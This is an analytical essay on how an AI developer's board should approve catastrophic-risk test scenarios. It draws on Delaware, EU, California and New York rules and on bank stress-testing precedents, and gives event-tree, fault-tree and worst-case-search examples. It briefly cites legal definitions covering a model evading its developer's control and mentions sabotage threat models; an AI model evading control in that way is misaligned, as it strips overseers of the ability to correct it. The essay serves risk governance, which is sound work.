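OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Under Delaware's statute, directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter.

Whether a company is a public benefit corporation can change which scenarios are worth spending money to prevent. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so a disaster that bankrupts the company and kills a thousand people is financially about as bad for them as one that bankrupts it and kills ten million. Directors of an ordinary company can still spend money on preventing the larger disaster, and can usually find a business reason for it. But directors of a public benefit corporation have to take the additional deaths into account, which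 gives them a much stronger reason to care about the most extreme scenarios.

The statute gives outsiders very little power to enforce this. Members of the public can't sue over how directors struck the balance. Shareholders can sue only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The directors will win if their decision was informed, free of personal conflicts and not so bad that no sensible person would have approved it. Directors therefore have more freedom to choose expensive scenarios, but nobody can easily force them to.

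OpenAI accepted a stricter rule in its agreement with California. On questions of safety and security, the operating company's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. Choosing which catastrophes to test for is presumably such a question. If so, the directors may not exclude a scenario because it would delay a profitable release, although that concern might still influence the managers who prepare the list.

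### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks to areas such as public health and security. *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, points out that the Act regulates AI systems, not the boards that govern them. The European Commission's separate *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more relevant to boards, and is the only one of these rulebooks that explicitly requires scenarios.

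The Code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The underlying duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the overview says the Commission will start enforcing them on August 2, 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the Code when it came out, but Meta refused.

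Signatories must always examine the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation, which OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also lists. They must also follow a structured process to look for other risks. For each risk they identify, they must develop scenarios that are "appropriate" in number and detail. They must then base their risk modelling on these scenarios and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Where they have no good numbers, they can use a verbal rating such as "moderate".

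The Code doesn't specify who writes or approves the scenarios. For each model, a signatory must send the regulator, the EU's AI Office, a report on how it identified risks and what its modelling found. The Code doesn't explicitly require signatories to list the scenarios that staff considered and dropped.

A scenario set can also affect how much scrutiny a model gets. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, which removes some duties, including publishing a summary of the model's report. One condition is that the developer foresees no materially different scenario for the new model. The model may therefore qualify more easily if staff fail to imagine a new route to harm. The developer has to justify its claim to the AI Office, but directors would also do well to ask who looked for new scenarios and how thoroughly.

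The Code separates four jobs: overseeing the risk process, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the overseers that the process is adequate. Signatories must divide these among the board, executives, operational teams and any auditors in a way that suits the company. The Commission will presume that a company has done this properly if it follows a more specific model. In that model, a board committee oversees the process, the executives who run research or products manage the risks, and an executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors how those risks are managed. A head of internal audit or someone similar reports to the overseers on whether the process works.

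Even under this model, a council or other "suitable independent body" can do the overseeing instead of a board committee. A committee that does oversee the process could fulfil its role by checking that competent people chose the scenarios in a sensible way, without approving the scenarios itself.

The Code is similarly flexible about who approves the safety framework. A developer must have "confirmed" its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, and the framework must explain how the company will confirm later versions. "Confirmed" means only that the framework has received whatever approvals the company's own procedures require, which could be a board vote or just the chief executive's signature. The Code comes closest to board approval in a passage about smaller companies, where it suggests that directors might approve the periodic assessment of the framework.

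### California's SB 53

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do at least one of the following:

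- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and a fall in share value, which does not count as property damage. It also leaves out some plausible disasters. A cyberattack that killed hundreds of hospital patients would qualify if the model acted on its own, but probably not if a criminal gang directed the model at every step. Slow harm spread over thousands of separate incidents could also fall outside the definition. Scenarios that covered only the statutory definition would leave serious gaps, so directors should treat it as a minimum.

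A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models inside the company. Another is "internal governance practices" to make sure people carry out the rest. The law doesn't specify what those practices should be, so a framework that gave every decision to executives could satisfy it. The developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model, but it does not have to list its scenarios.

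Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's attorney general can seek. If a company promised in its framework that the board would approve every threat model, skipping the vote could break the law. The penalty makes such promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason not to make them. A company can also withdraw a promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

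The penalty is small for companies of this size, and the more important effect on directors may come through Delaware corporate law. Ignoring the framework can now be illegal, so a board that knows its managers are ignoring it would find it harder to call the problem an ordinary business risk.

The law mentions directors only in its section on whistleblowers. Large developers must let employees who work on the most serious safety risks report anonymously that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger, or is breaking the law. The company must share these reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused of wrongdoing in the report. An employee who thinks the company has overlooked a scenario won't always have grounds to use this process. But a report of a neglected danger would reach the board directly, and directors would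 find it hard to claim afterwards that nobody had warned them.

### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments align it with California's law and take effect on January 1, 2027.

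The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same thresholds for size and computing power as California's law. It also requires developers to publish a framework that covers internal governance practices, though New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The act assigns no duties to directors and has no equivalent of California's quarterly reports to them.

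New York's requirements may become stricter later. The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and lets the office write further rules on reporting and publication. The office could use this power to ask for more information about scenarios, but its authority to require directors to approve them is less clear.

As of December 2, 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The Trump administration has tried to override state laws through an executive order and other non-legislative measures. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have stopped states from adding their own rules on AI developers' risk transparency, audits and incident reports. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband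 Breakfast, 2026) describes a planned rewrite that would preserve stronger state laws.

### Required, encouraged and left to the company

As of December 2026, a Delaware developer's directors must try in good faith to stay informed about the risks central to its business, and must not knowingly ignore warnings. A developer large enough to be covered by SB 53 must also publish a framework, follow it and send employees' safety disclosures to the board. Only companies that follow the EU Code make a firm commitment to develop scenarios. A company that shows compliance with the AI Act in another way must still assess its systemic risks, which would be hard to do without something like a scenario.

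The EU encourages companies to assign oversight to a board committee or another independent body, and to have someone check the process on that body's behalf. Delaware's courts may hold a lack of good minutes against directors.

The company decides almost everything else about the scenario set. It can have directors approve the scenarios, only the threat models, or neither. It also decides whether directors see the rejected scenarios and how long they have to read the list before a model's release. A board could meet every specific requirement of the AI laws without learning that its staff had considered a scenario involving an expert team and left it out.

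## Deciding what the board should approve

The law leaves each developer to decide how much of the scenario work its directors should approve. The directors could approve every scenario. They could instead approve the criteria for choosing scenarios, how severe the scenarios must be, and what they must cover, while keeping the right to add some of their own. They could see only the results. Or an outside body, such as a regulator, could set some or all of the scenarios.

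An AI developer's board should probably approve the scenarios' criteria, severity and coverage, and see the list of scenarios, including those staff left out, before testing starts. Once a suitable outside body exists, it should add a few scenarios that every developer must use. Large banks divide the work roughly this way, and their rules are the most useful precedent, although AI differs from banking in ways that affect how the work should be divided.

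### Approving every scenario

If directors vote on every scenario, none can later claim they didn't know what the company was testing for. They have to receive the list before the tests, when adding an attacker takes a few weeks of staff time. Executives who want to leave out an expensive scenario must do so in front of people who can dismiss them. The vote also counts as a decision, and the business judgment rule protects decisions.

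Directors might approve the list without reading it. American bank regulators ran into this problem after giving boards too many tasks. The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Guidance on Supervisory Expectation for Boards of Directors* (2017) describes the findings of a multi-year review. The Fed identified 27 of its own letters to banks for possible revision or withdrawal, which together contained more than 170 expectations of boards. Some of the letters covered subjects as narrow as farm loans and lending against oil and gas reserves.

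The Fed concluded that boards often spent a lot of time on tasks outside their core responsibilities, and might neglect strategy and risk as a result. The quantity and complexity of the information they received could also overwhelm them. Some of this evidence came from independent directors, who have an interest in being asked to do less. But the Fed was criticising its own letters, which makes the conclusion easier to believe. The Federal Reserve (2021) revised twelve of the letters, made nine inactive and kept six as they were.

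This experience is a better argument against having directors approve tests than against having them approve scenarios. Anthropic's eight scenarios for known weapons would fit on a few pages. A risk committee could properly read eight scenarios, or even forty, but not the hundreds of tests that staff might derive from them.

Blurred responsibility is a more serious problem. Suppose directors approve a list of 30 scenarios and an attacker later uses a route that isn't on it. The head of safety can reasonably say that the board approved the list, and the directors can reasonably say that they relied on the head of safety. The Fed found that its letters had made the duties of boards and executives increasingly hard to tell apart. Where a letter assigned a task to "board and senior management", the Fed proposed in most cases to leave it to senior management alone.

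A vote on every scenario would also slow the work. If staff learn of a new method of attack six weeks before the next board meeting, they must either wait or test without permission. The company could let staff add scenarios at any time and require approval only for removing them. That would avoid most of the delay, but the board would no longer be approving every scenario. If the company accepts that, it would do better to ask which decisions about scenarios its directors are suited to make.

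### Approving the criteria, severity and coverage

Directors are well placed to decide how bad a disaster the company must prepare for. A virologist can estimate how many people a pathogen might kill, but has no special authority on whether the company should delay a product by three months to guard against it. Directors are also well placed to decide which threats the company must always consider, such as a well-funded attacker or one of its own employees.

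Directors risk approving a standard too vague to affect which scenarios staff test. Suppose the board requires scenarios to be "severe but plausible", a phrase that bank supervisors use. The lone novice and the expert team both meet that standard, so staff could test against the novice alone and still comply. A more useful standard would require at least four scenarios for each threat model involving weapons: one with a novice, one with a team that has a few million dollars and recent PhDs, one with an insider, and one that starts with an accident. Staff would then have to write the expert-team scenario or explain to the board why it made no sense. Directors could check whether any of the four was missing without knowing any virology.

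International banking standards on stress testing come close to this arrangement. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, issued them after the 2008 crisis exposed weaknesses in earlier stress tests. The current version, *Stress testing principles* (2018), remains in force, and the committee included it in a consolidated set of guidelines in January 2026. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on stress testing* (2018) give more detailed instructions for designing and running these tests in the European Union, and the authority still lists them as applicable.

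Under the Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026), the board or another sufficiently senior body approves the objectives of a bank's stress testing. The board is ultimately responsible for the whole framework, but can have senior managers or a committee develop it and carry it out. Directors, or the senior body acting for them, must understand the framework well enough to challenge the choice of scenarios and the main assumptions. The severity of the scenarios should reflect the board's risk appetite. If the bank leaves an important risk out of its scenarios, it should explain and document the omission.

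The Basel Committee does not ask directors to vote on the scenarios and does not mention a right to add one. It also repeatedly allows a senior body to act in place of the board, which a reluctant bank could use to limit directors' involvement. Even so, it asks much more of a bank's directors than any AI developer asks of its own directors in its published policy.

### What American rules require of bank boards

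The American rule on banks' own stress tests, the eCFR's *Company-Run Stress Test Requirements for Certain U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (2014, amended several times since), requires a bank's board or one of its committees to review and approve the policies and procedures for stress testing at least once in every year that the bank runs a test. Senior managers set up the controls and documentation. The directors receive a summary of the results and must take them into account when planning how much capital the bank needs. Capital here means the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything.

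The Federal Reserve (2015) issued further guidance on capital planning, which since 2021 has applied only to the handful of American banks that matter most to the global financial system. It expects senior managers to choose scenarios that suit the bank's particular weaknesses, after consulting risk experts and business managers from across the company. The board approves the capital plan every year. It should also see the key assumptions behind the projections, and how much the projections would change if those assumptions were wrong.

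An AI developer could copy that last requirement. A director can't check whether a novice would need weeks of help to make a weapon. But if staff explain that the model looks safe only if that assumption holds, the director knows to ask about it and about what the company would do if it were false.

After its review, the Federal Reserve also issued general guidance for boards, *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* (SR 21-3, February 2021), which covers most American banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets. Under the guidance, an effective board sets the bank's strategy and risk appetite, tells managers what information it needs, holds them to account, supports independent risk and audit staff, and stays capable of doing all this. The guidance leaves most daily and operational decisions to management. It still seems to be in force, since the Federal Reserve's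 *Regulatory Developments* includes nothing that alters it among the main changes from late November 2025 to May 2026.

SR 21-3 narrowed the board's job, but directors still have an active role. They can read summaries of long policies if these are detailed enough for an informed decision. They can also speak to staff below the level of the chief executive's direct reports and hire outside advisers. These powers partly address the complaint that directors lack expertise. For example, a risk committee could pay an independent biologist to spend two days reading the list of scenarios and noting what is missing, which would cost very little compared with training a model.

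Directors should be able to add scenarios but not to delete them on their own initiative. A poor addition wastes some staff time, but if a director removes a good scenario because it seems far-fetched, nobody may find the weakness it would have revealed. Additions still need some limit, since directors could propose more scenarios than staff can test. The risk committee could agree on additions as a group and hear from staff about which tests they would have to postpone.

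### Starting from the harm the company won't accept

British rules on operational resilience give boards a different way to influence scenarios. Since March 2022, banks and insurers have had to identify their important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, the most disruption they could allow before it caused intolerable harm. The board must approve both the services and the tolerances. Staff then test whether the company could stay within the tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

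A bank's board might decide, for example, that customers must never go more than two days without being able to make payments. It can leave staff to work out whether a cyberattack, a flood or a botched software update could cause a longer outage. This lets the directors decide what would be intolerable, a question they understand, without having to predict the cause.

An AI developer's board could set tolerances of this kind, such as a one-day limit on how long unvetted people could have unfiltered access to a model without the company noticing. Staff would then have a definite outcome to start a reverse stress test from. The method works less well for new weapons, because the only tolerance most people would be comfortable announcing is "no deaths", which no company can guarantee.

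Insurers have a similar practice, the own risk and solvency assessment, in which a company judges how much capital its own risks require instead of relying only on a standard regulatory calculation. European supervisors expect the insurer's board to steer how the company carries out the assessment and to challenge the results. To steer the assessment, the board has to get involved before there are any results, when a missing scenario is easiest to add.

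### Seeing only the results

Letting experts choose the scenarios and showing directors the results would be faster and would leave no doubt about who was responsible. If staff chose badly, executives couldn't blame the board for approving the list. Directors would also be freer to criticise the list, because people tend to defend what they have voted for. The main AI developers work roughly this way today.

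Management would be evaluating its own work, so directors could receive an accurate report on the novice tests and never learn that nobody had tested the expert team.

The American stress-test rule requires managers to give bank boards only a summary of the results, but those boards have two protections. The eCFR text requires every covered bank to use the Federal Reserve's scenarios as a minimum, and directors have already approved the bank's own procedures. An AI developer's directors who saw only results would have neither protection, because managers would have chosen all the scenarios under procedures the board had not approved.

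Internal audit can reduce this problem. An internal audit team checks whether a company's risk management works, and it reports directly to the board, independently of senior executives. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers should have such a team. He relies on the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, and they are mainly responsible for its risks. The second line is risk and compliance staff, who support and challenge the first. The third is internal auditors, who tell the board whether the whole system is working.

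An auditor could check whether staff had followed the criteria for choosing scenarios, recorded a reason for each exclusion, and answered the biologist who objected. Directors could not easily do this themselves. Schuett also suggests that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers, who may know about a scenario their managers dropped.

Schuett acknowledges that audit adds friction, that senior managers can gain influence over the auditors, and that the benefits depend on having people who can recognise a poor practice. Finding such people is particularly difficult in AI, where few understand both auditing and the science. An auditor can easily see that a file lacks a reason, but may not notice that the reason given is wrong. Auditors also need criteria to audit against, so they are much more useful if the board has already approved some.

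### Letting an outside body set the scenarios

A regulator has no product to release, so it has less reason than a developer to choose easy scenarios. It can also give every company the same scenarios, which makes the results comparable and prevents a company from looking stronger than its competitors by choosing milder ones. In the Fed's main scenario for 2026, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Fed applied this scenario to 32 large banks.

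Another argument concerns legitimacy. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should in principle set the tolerance for AI risk through a democratic process, as they do in aviation, because society accepts the risk. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard professor, went further after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned within a week. According to Board Agenda, Tallarita argued that corporate governance can help during a transition but cannot replace public control of catastrophic risks in the long term.

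Tallarita is probably right that no board can do this job alone. A board can be replaced, and it can lose a dispute with investors and staff even when it has the formal power to win. His argument supports adding public oversight, but it leaves open what a board should do while developers still choose their own scenarios.

If an outside body set all the scenarios, every company would share that body's blind spots. Directors might also stop looking for other scenarios because the company had passed the official test. The Basel Committee tells banks to supplement their supervisors' scenarios with ones that address their own vulnerabilities. This seems even more important in AI, where one company may sell access to a model, another may publish it for anyone to download, and a third may use its best model only internally.

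Outside bodies can also change how demanding their scenarios are, and a regulator that weakens a scenario weakens it for the whole industry. On September 30, 2026, the Fed's governors voted 6–1 to reform the bank stress tests (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will ask for public comments on its scenarios every year and average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes to reduce yearly swings in capital requirements by about half, according to the Brazilian article *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* (TNOnline). Michael Barr, who voted against the changes, said they would significantly weaken the test and leave it without credibility.

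Public consultation won't necessarily catch the mistakes. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* records only five comments, although the scenarios affected some of the world's largest banks. In AI, attackers could also learn from the published details, and a developer could train its classifier on the published questions and pass without becoming much safer. An outside body could avoid most of these problems by publishing a general description of each scenario and keeping the test questions secret.

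Under the bank rule, the Fed can require a bank to use an additional scenario because of its size, activities or financial condition. The Fed must notify the bank by the end of the previous year and explain why. The bank then has 14 days to ask the Fed to reconsider, and the Fed has 14 days to reply. AI models change too quickly for a yearly deadline, but a similarly short objection period would let a developer point out a mistake without delaying the test for months.

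### Where the comparison with banks fails

A bank's stress test produces a number that directors can compare with a legal minimum. Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, adjusted for risk, so its capital ratio is 12%. If it lost $5 billion in a recession and its assets stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 7%. The Federal Reserve uses the results of its tests in part to decide how much capital large banks must have, so a bad result can directly raise a bank's requirement.

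AI has no equivalent of the capital ratio. If a classifier blocks 97% of dangerous questions, directors still can't tell whether the model is safe. An attacker who needs only one answer and tries 50 times would get it about 78% of the time, assuming each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success. An attacker who needs 50 different answers, and has one attempt at each, would have almost no chance. The same test result could therefore be alarming or reassuring, depending on the scenario. This is a strong reason for an AI developer's directors to look at scenarios and assumptions more closely than a bank's directors need to.

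Banks also have a long record of losses, so a regulator can look up how many borrowers stopped paying when house prices crashed in the past. The record is imperfect, and the Basel Committee accepts that banks may need invented scenarios when their data contain no severe crisis. But an AI developer has no past engineered pandemic to refer to. If its board sets a severity standard, such as preparing for any event that could kill 10,000 people, the number will depend more on the board's judgement about what matters than on evidence about what is likely.

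The last difference is who suffers. A bank failure hurts many people who never owned its shares, as the 2008 crisis showed, but the shareholders' capital absorbs the first losses. No amount of capital would protect the victims of a biological attack. It makes some sense for a bank's scenarios to reflect its own board's risk appetite, because the bank's owners have a lot to lose and a regulator sets a minimum. An AI developer's board would set a risk appetite mainly on behalf of people who have no vote.

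An outside minimum for severity would answer this best. Until one exists, a board could publish its standard and invite comments from outside the industry. Campos and colleagues suggest that developers consult the public when they set a risk tolerance, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. A company could still ignore the comments, but it would have to do so openly.

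### Who should decide what

The table sets out a recommended division of decisions for an AI developer, though no developer is known to use it in full. "Board" includes a risk committee acting for the board. "Executive" means a senior manager who is not responsible for the product's sales or release date, so that the person approving the list has less reason to keep it short.

The row on exclusions is less strict than the proposal by Campos and colleagues, who would let a developer exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. That is a good rule for dropping a whole threat model, but it would exclude almost no individual scenarios, because experts disagree about nearly all of them and staff can always think of another variation.

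To avoid delay, staff can add scenarios at any time without permission. The board should receive the list before testing starts, with a short deadline for additions, and testing should go ahead if no director responds. If staff discover an urgent danger, they should test for it immediately and tell the board afterwards.

| Decision | Who prepares it | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Criteria:** how staff choose scenarios, and which attackers and causes they must cover | Technical staff and the executive | Board, at least once a year | The criteria influence every later list and change slowly enough for a board to keep up with them. |
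| **Severity:** how much harm the company must prepare for | Executive, with advice from staff and outsiders | Board, which may go above any outside minimum but not below it | This is largely a value judgement, and most of the people at risk are outside the company. |
| **Scenario list** | Technical staff | Executive; the board may add scenarios, and an outside body may require some | Staff know the science, and one named executive remains responsible for gaps. |
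| **Exclusions** | Technical staff, who record each serious candidate they dropped and why | Executive for single scenarios; board for a whole threat model or a required type of attacker | A missing scenario produces no bad test result, so directors need another way to find out about it. |
| **Assumptions** | Technical staff, who show which ones could reverse the conclusion | Executive, after a challenge from the board; internal audit checks that someone answered it | Directors can't verify the science, but they can ask what happens if an important assumption is wrong. |
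| **Results** | Technical staff, who include the limitations of the tests | Executive if the risk is within the board's tolerance; board if it is above the tolerance or too uncertain to tell | Executives can act quickly on ordinary results but can't accept more risk than the board has agreed to. |

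## How technical staff draw up and narrow the list

Technical staff have to write the list of scenarios before a board can approve any. They collect hazards, turn each one into a chain of events, estimate how likely and how harmful the chain is, and cut the list to a size they can test. Banks can automate part of this work by using a computer to search for the worst scenario that is still plausible. AI developers don't have the data for that, so they rely much more on expert judgement.

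### Listing the hazards

A hazard is something, such as a model's ability to find flaws in software, that could start a chain of events leading to harm. Campos and colleagues advise developers to begin with published catalogues of AI risks, then add open-ended red teaming, in which people look for dangers in a model without a fixed list of categories. Red teaming can find hazards that the catalogues miss. For example, it might show that a model can read very long documents, which would let a user supply biology missing from its training. Staff who had assumed the model could help only with the biology it had learned would then have to revise the threat model.

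Staff can also work through the properties of the system one by one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues published in 2025. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what it can reach and do, such as running code) and the parts of society it could affect. They ask what harm could follow if the system is good at something, and if it is bad at it. People who worry about very clever models can easily forget to ask about weaknesses. Anthropic's sabotage threat model covers these by including innocent mistakes that a model makes when the stakes are high.

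For deliberate misuse, staff can combine a list of attackers with lists of targets and methods. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) did this for cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, using existing classifications of attackers, from amateur hackers to the most capable states, and of targets, such as hospitals and banks. They got 560 combinations, many of which made little sense, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defence target. But the method makes staff consider combinations they might otherwise have overlooked, even if they then reject them.

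### Drawing an event tree

An event tree starts from one event and branches wherever things could go either way. Suppose that about twice a year an engineer at an AI developer changes a setting and accidentally turns off the filters on one product. Staff then estimate three chances, all invented here:

- An automatic alarm misses the fault: 10%.
- A weekly manual check also misses it: 30%.
- A malicious user finds the gap before staff do: 20%.

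Multiplying these gives a 0.6% chance per accident that a malicious user gets unfiltered access. With two accidents a year, the company should expect this to happen about once every 83 years.

This calculation is correct only if each percentage is the chance of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the alarm and the weekly check both depend on the same log, and the alarm fails only when the log is missing. The weekly check will then fail every time the alarm does. The chance for each accident rises from 0.6% to 2%, and the expected frequency rises to about once in 25 years. This is a realistic worry because the setting that turned off Anthropic's filters on its contractor platforms also turned off logging.

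The tree is useful even if nobody trusts its percentages. Staff can see that a second check adds little if it uses the same log as the first, and they can fix that without knowing how many users are malicious.

### Working backwards

In a reverse stress test of the same product, staff would start by assuming that a malicious person had used the unfiltered model for a month and nobody at the company had noticed. For this to happen, the person must have had access, and every check must have failed. Staff would then list the ways the person could have gotten access, such as through a faulty setting, a customer with an exemption, a contractor, a dishonest employee or a stolen copy of the model. Any one of these would be enough to provide access.

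Engineers call the resulting diagram a fault tree. They multiply the chances of events that must all happen, as in the event tree. When any one of several events would be enough, they calculate the chance that none happens and subtract it from one. If three independent routes have yearly chances of 2%, 3% and 5%, the chance that none occurs is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 90.3%, so the chance of at least one is about 9.7%.

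A route that nobody wrote down adds nothing to this total. Statisticians can add a "leak" term, an allowance for causes missing from the diagram. A 5% allowance would raise the total in this example from 9.7% to about 14%. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity and acknowledged that they had not included every route. That is reasonable in the first version of a method, but directors who receive such a figure should know that it omits any routes that staff did not think of.

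Staff also have to decide how finely to divide each chain. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests. But an expert who estimates a broad step, such as whether a state's hackers would get into a network at all, can draw on experience of many routes. Once staff split that step into named routes, experts estimate only those routes and leave out any others. Murray and colleagues therefore split steps until an expert can estimate them, and stop earlier if good data exist for the broad step but not for its parts.

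### Removing duplicates and choosing

By this stage staff may have hundreds of candidate scenarios, many nearly the same. A sensible rule is to merge two scenarios only if staff expect the safeguards to perform the same way in both, for the same reason. For example, a poisoner who pays for the model with a stolen card and one who borrows a friend's account are duplicates if staff are testing the filter on dangerous questions, but not if they are testing identity checks. The lone novice and the expert team should stay separate under the same rule.

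To reduce their 560 combinations, Murray and colleagues looked at which attacks had been common in the past and removed the unrealistic ones. They then made sure the remaining scenarios covered different ways AI helps attackers: making them more skilled, letting them attack more often, and making new kinds of attack possible.

Murray and colleagues accept that this favours familiar attacks. Experts had suggested stranger possibilities, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-powered computer worm. Murray and colleagues think the bias may be justified because they were looking only 12 months ahead, when novel attacks would probably be a small part of the total risk. This argument is fair for a typical year's losses from cybercrime but much weaker for catastrophes, because a disaster on an unprecedented scale may well happen in a way nobody has seen before.

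Anthropic uses similar criteria to choose its threat models. It looks for threats that are both highly likely and highly damaging, and where AI clearly adds to what other technologies already make possible. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. Anthropic also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether there would be much warning. Staff could also use the amount of warning to choose between individual scenarios. A company can wait a little if it is likely to see small versions of a problem first, but it has to prepare in advance if the first sign would be the disaster itself.

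### How banks search for the worst case

Choosing scenarios by hand can give a false sense of safety, even when the scenarios look severe. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues propose a systematic search instead in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (2009). They define a scenario by the values of risk factors, such as interest rates and exchange rates. They limit how far a scenario may lie from normal conditions, then have a computer find the scenario with the largest expected loss within that limit.

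They measure plausibility with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts how many standard deviations a scenario is from the average while taking account of how the factors usually move together. A standard deviation is a measure of the typical size of a movement. If r is the list of values in the scenario, μ is the list of their averages, and Cov is a table of how much the factors vary, separately and together, then:

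distance = √[(r − μ)<sup>T</sup> Cov<sup>−1</sup> (r − μ)]

Suppose a bank cares about two factors. Let x be the rise in unemployment and y the fall in house prices, both in standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of 0.5. The formula becomes:

distance² = (x² − xy + y²) ÷ 0.75

The bank's loss is 3x + y, in millions of dollars, and its staff will consider any scenario within a distance of 3.

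A risk manager picks the scenario (3, 0), in which unemployment rises by three standard deviations and house prices stay at their average. The bank loses $9 million, but the scenario's distance is √(9 ÷ 0.75), or 3.46, which is over the limit. The scenario is less plausible than it looks because house prices usually fall when unemployment rises this much.

To find the worst allowed scenario, staff can first calculate the variance of the loss, which is 3² + 1² + (2 × 3 × 1 × 0.5) = 13. The standard deviation is √13, or about 3.61. When the loss is a simple weighted sum like this one, the worst loss within a distance of 3 is three standard deviations, or $10.8 million. It occurs at about (2.91, 2.08).

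The bank may still want a scenario in which unemployment rises by exactly three standard deviations. Breuer and colleagues show that such a scenario is most plausible when every other factor is set to its expected value given that rise. Here, that means house prices fall by 1.5 standard deviations. This change makes the manager's scenario more plausible and more severe.

| Scenario (x, y) | How staff chose it | Distance | Loss |
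|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | By hand, leaving house prices at their average | 3.46 | $9 million |
| (3, 1.5) | By hand, with the expected fall in house prices | 3.00 | $10.5 million |
| (2.91, 2.08) | By searching for the worst case | 3.00 | $10.8 million |

The difference can be far larger in practice. Breuer and colleagues modelled a bank that had made Swiss franc loans worth a total of €1 million to 100 fairly risky borrowers and expected a profit of about €16,000. In a hand-picked scenario where the economy shrank by 3%, at a distance of 5.42, the expected profit fell by only about €50. In the worst scenario at the same distance, the bank lost about €98,000, which was more than the capital that regulators required for the loans. The main danger was the exchange rate, because borrowers who earn euros may be unable to repay their loans if the franc rises.

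Later researchers have varied the method. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, search among whole probability distributions instead of single sets of values. Flood and Korenko (2013), in *Systematic Scenario Selection*, test a grid of widely spaced scenarios to reduce the risk of blind spots. They see this as a middle ground between ordinary and reverse stress tests.

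### What AI developers can borrow

The bank's search needs a joint distribution, which describes how likely each combination of the factors is. Banks estimate one from past data such as interest rates and national income. AI developers have no such record, and many of their factors have no natural scale, so nobody can say how many standard deviations separate a lone novice from an expert team. Any relationship that staff did measure might change when the next model came out.

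Attackers also respond to what a company does. Unlike a recession that hits a bank's loans, an attacker may try one safeguard after another until one fails. This makes the probabilities harder to estimate. It also makes it more important to look for the worst case, because some attackers will be looking for it too.

AI developers can still copy the order of the work. Staff can first decide what counts as plausible, for example any team with up to $5 million and no government help, and then look for the most harmful thing such a team could do. If they decided what was plausible after seeing the results, they would be tempted to call a scenario far-fetched because the model had done badly in it.

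Technical staff can also change related features of a scenario together. An attacking team with more money will probably also have better scientists, more accounts and more patience. A scenario with a rich attacker who otherwise behaves like a novice has the same flaw as an economic scenario with high unemployment and unchanged house prices.

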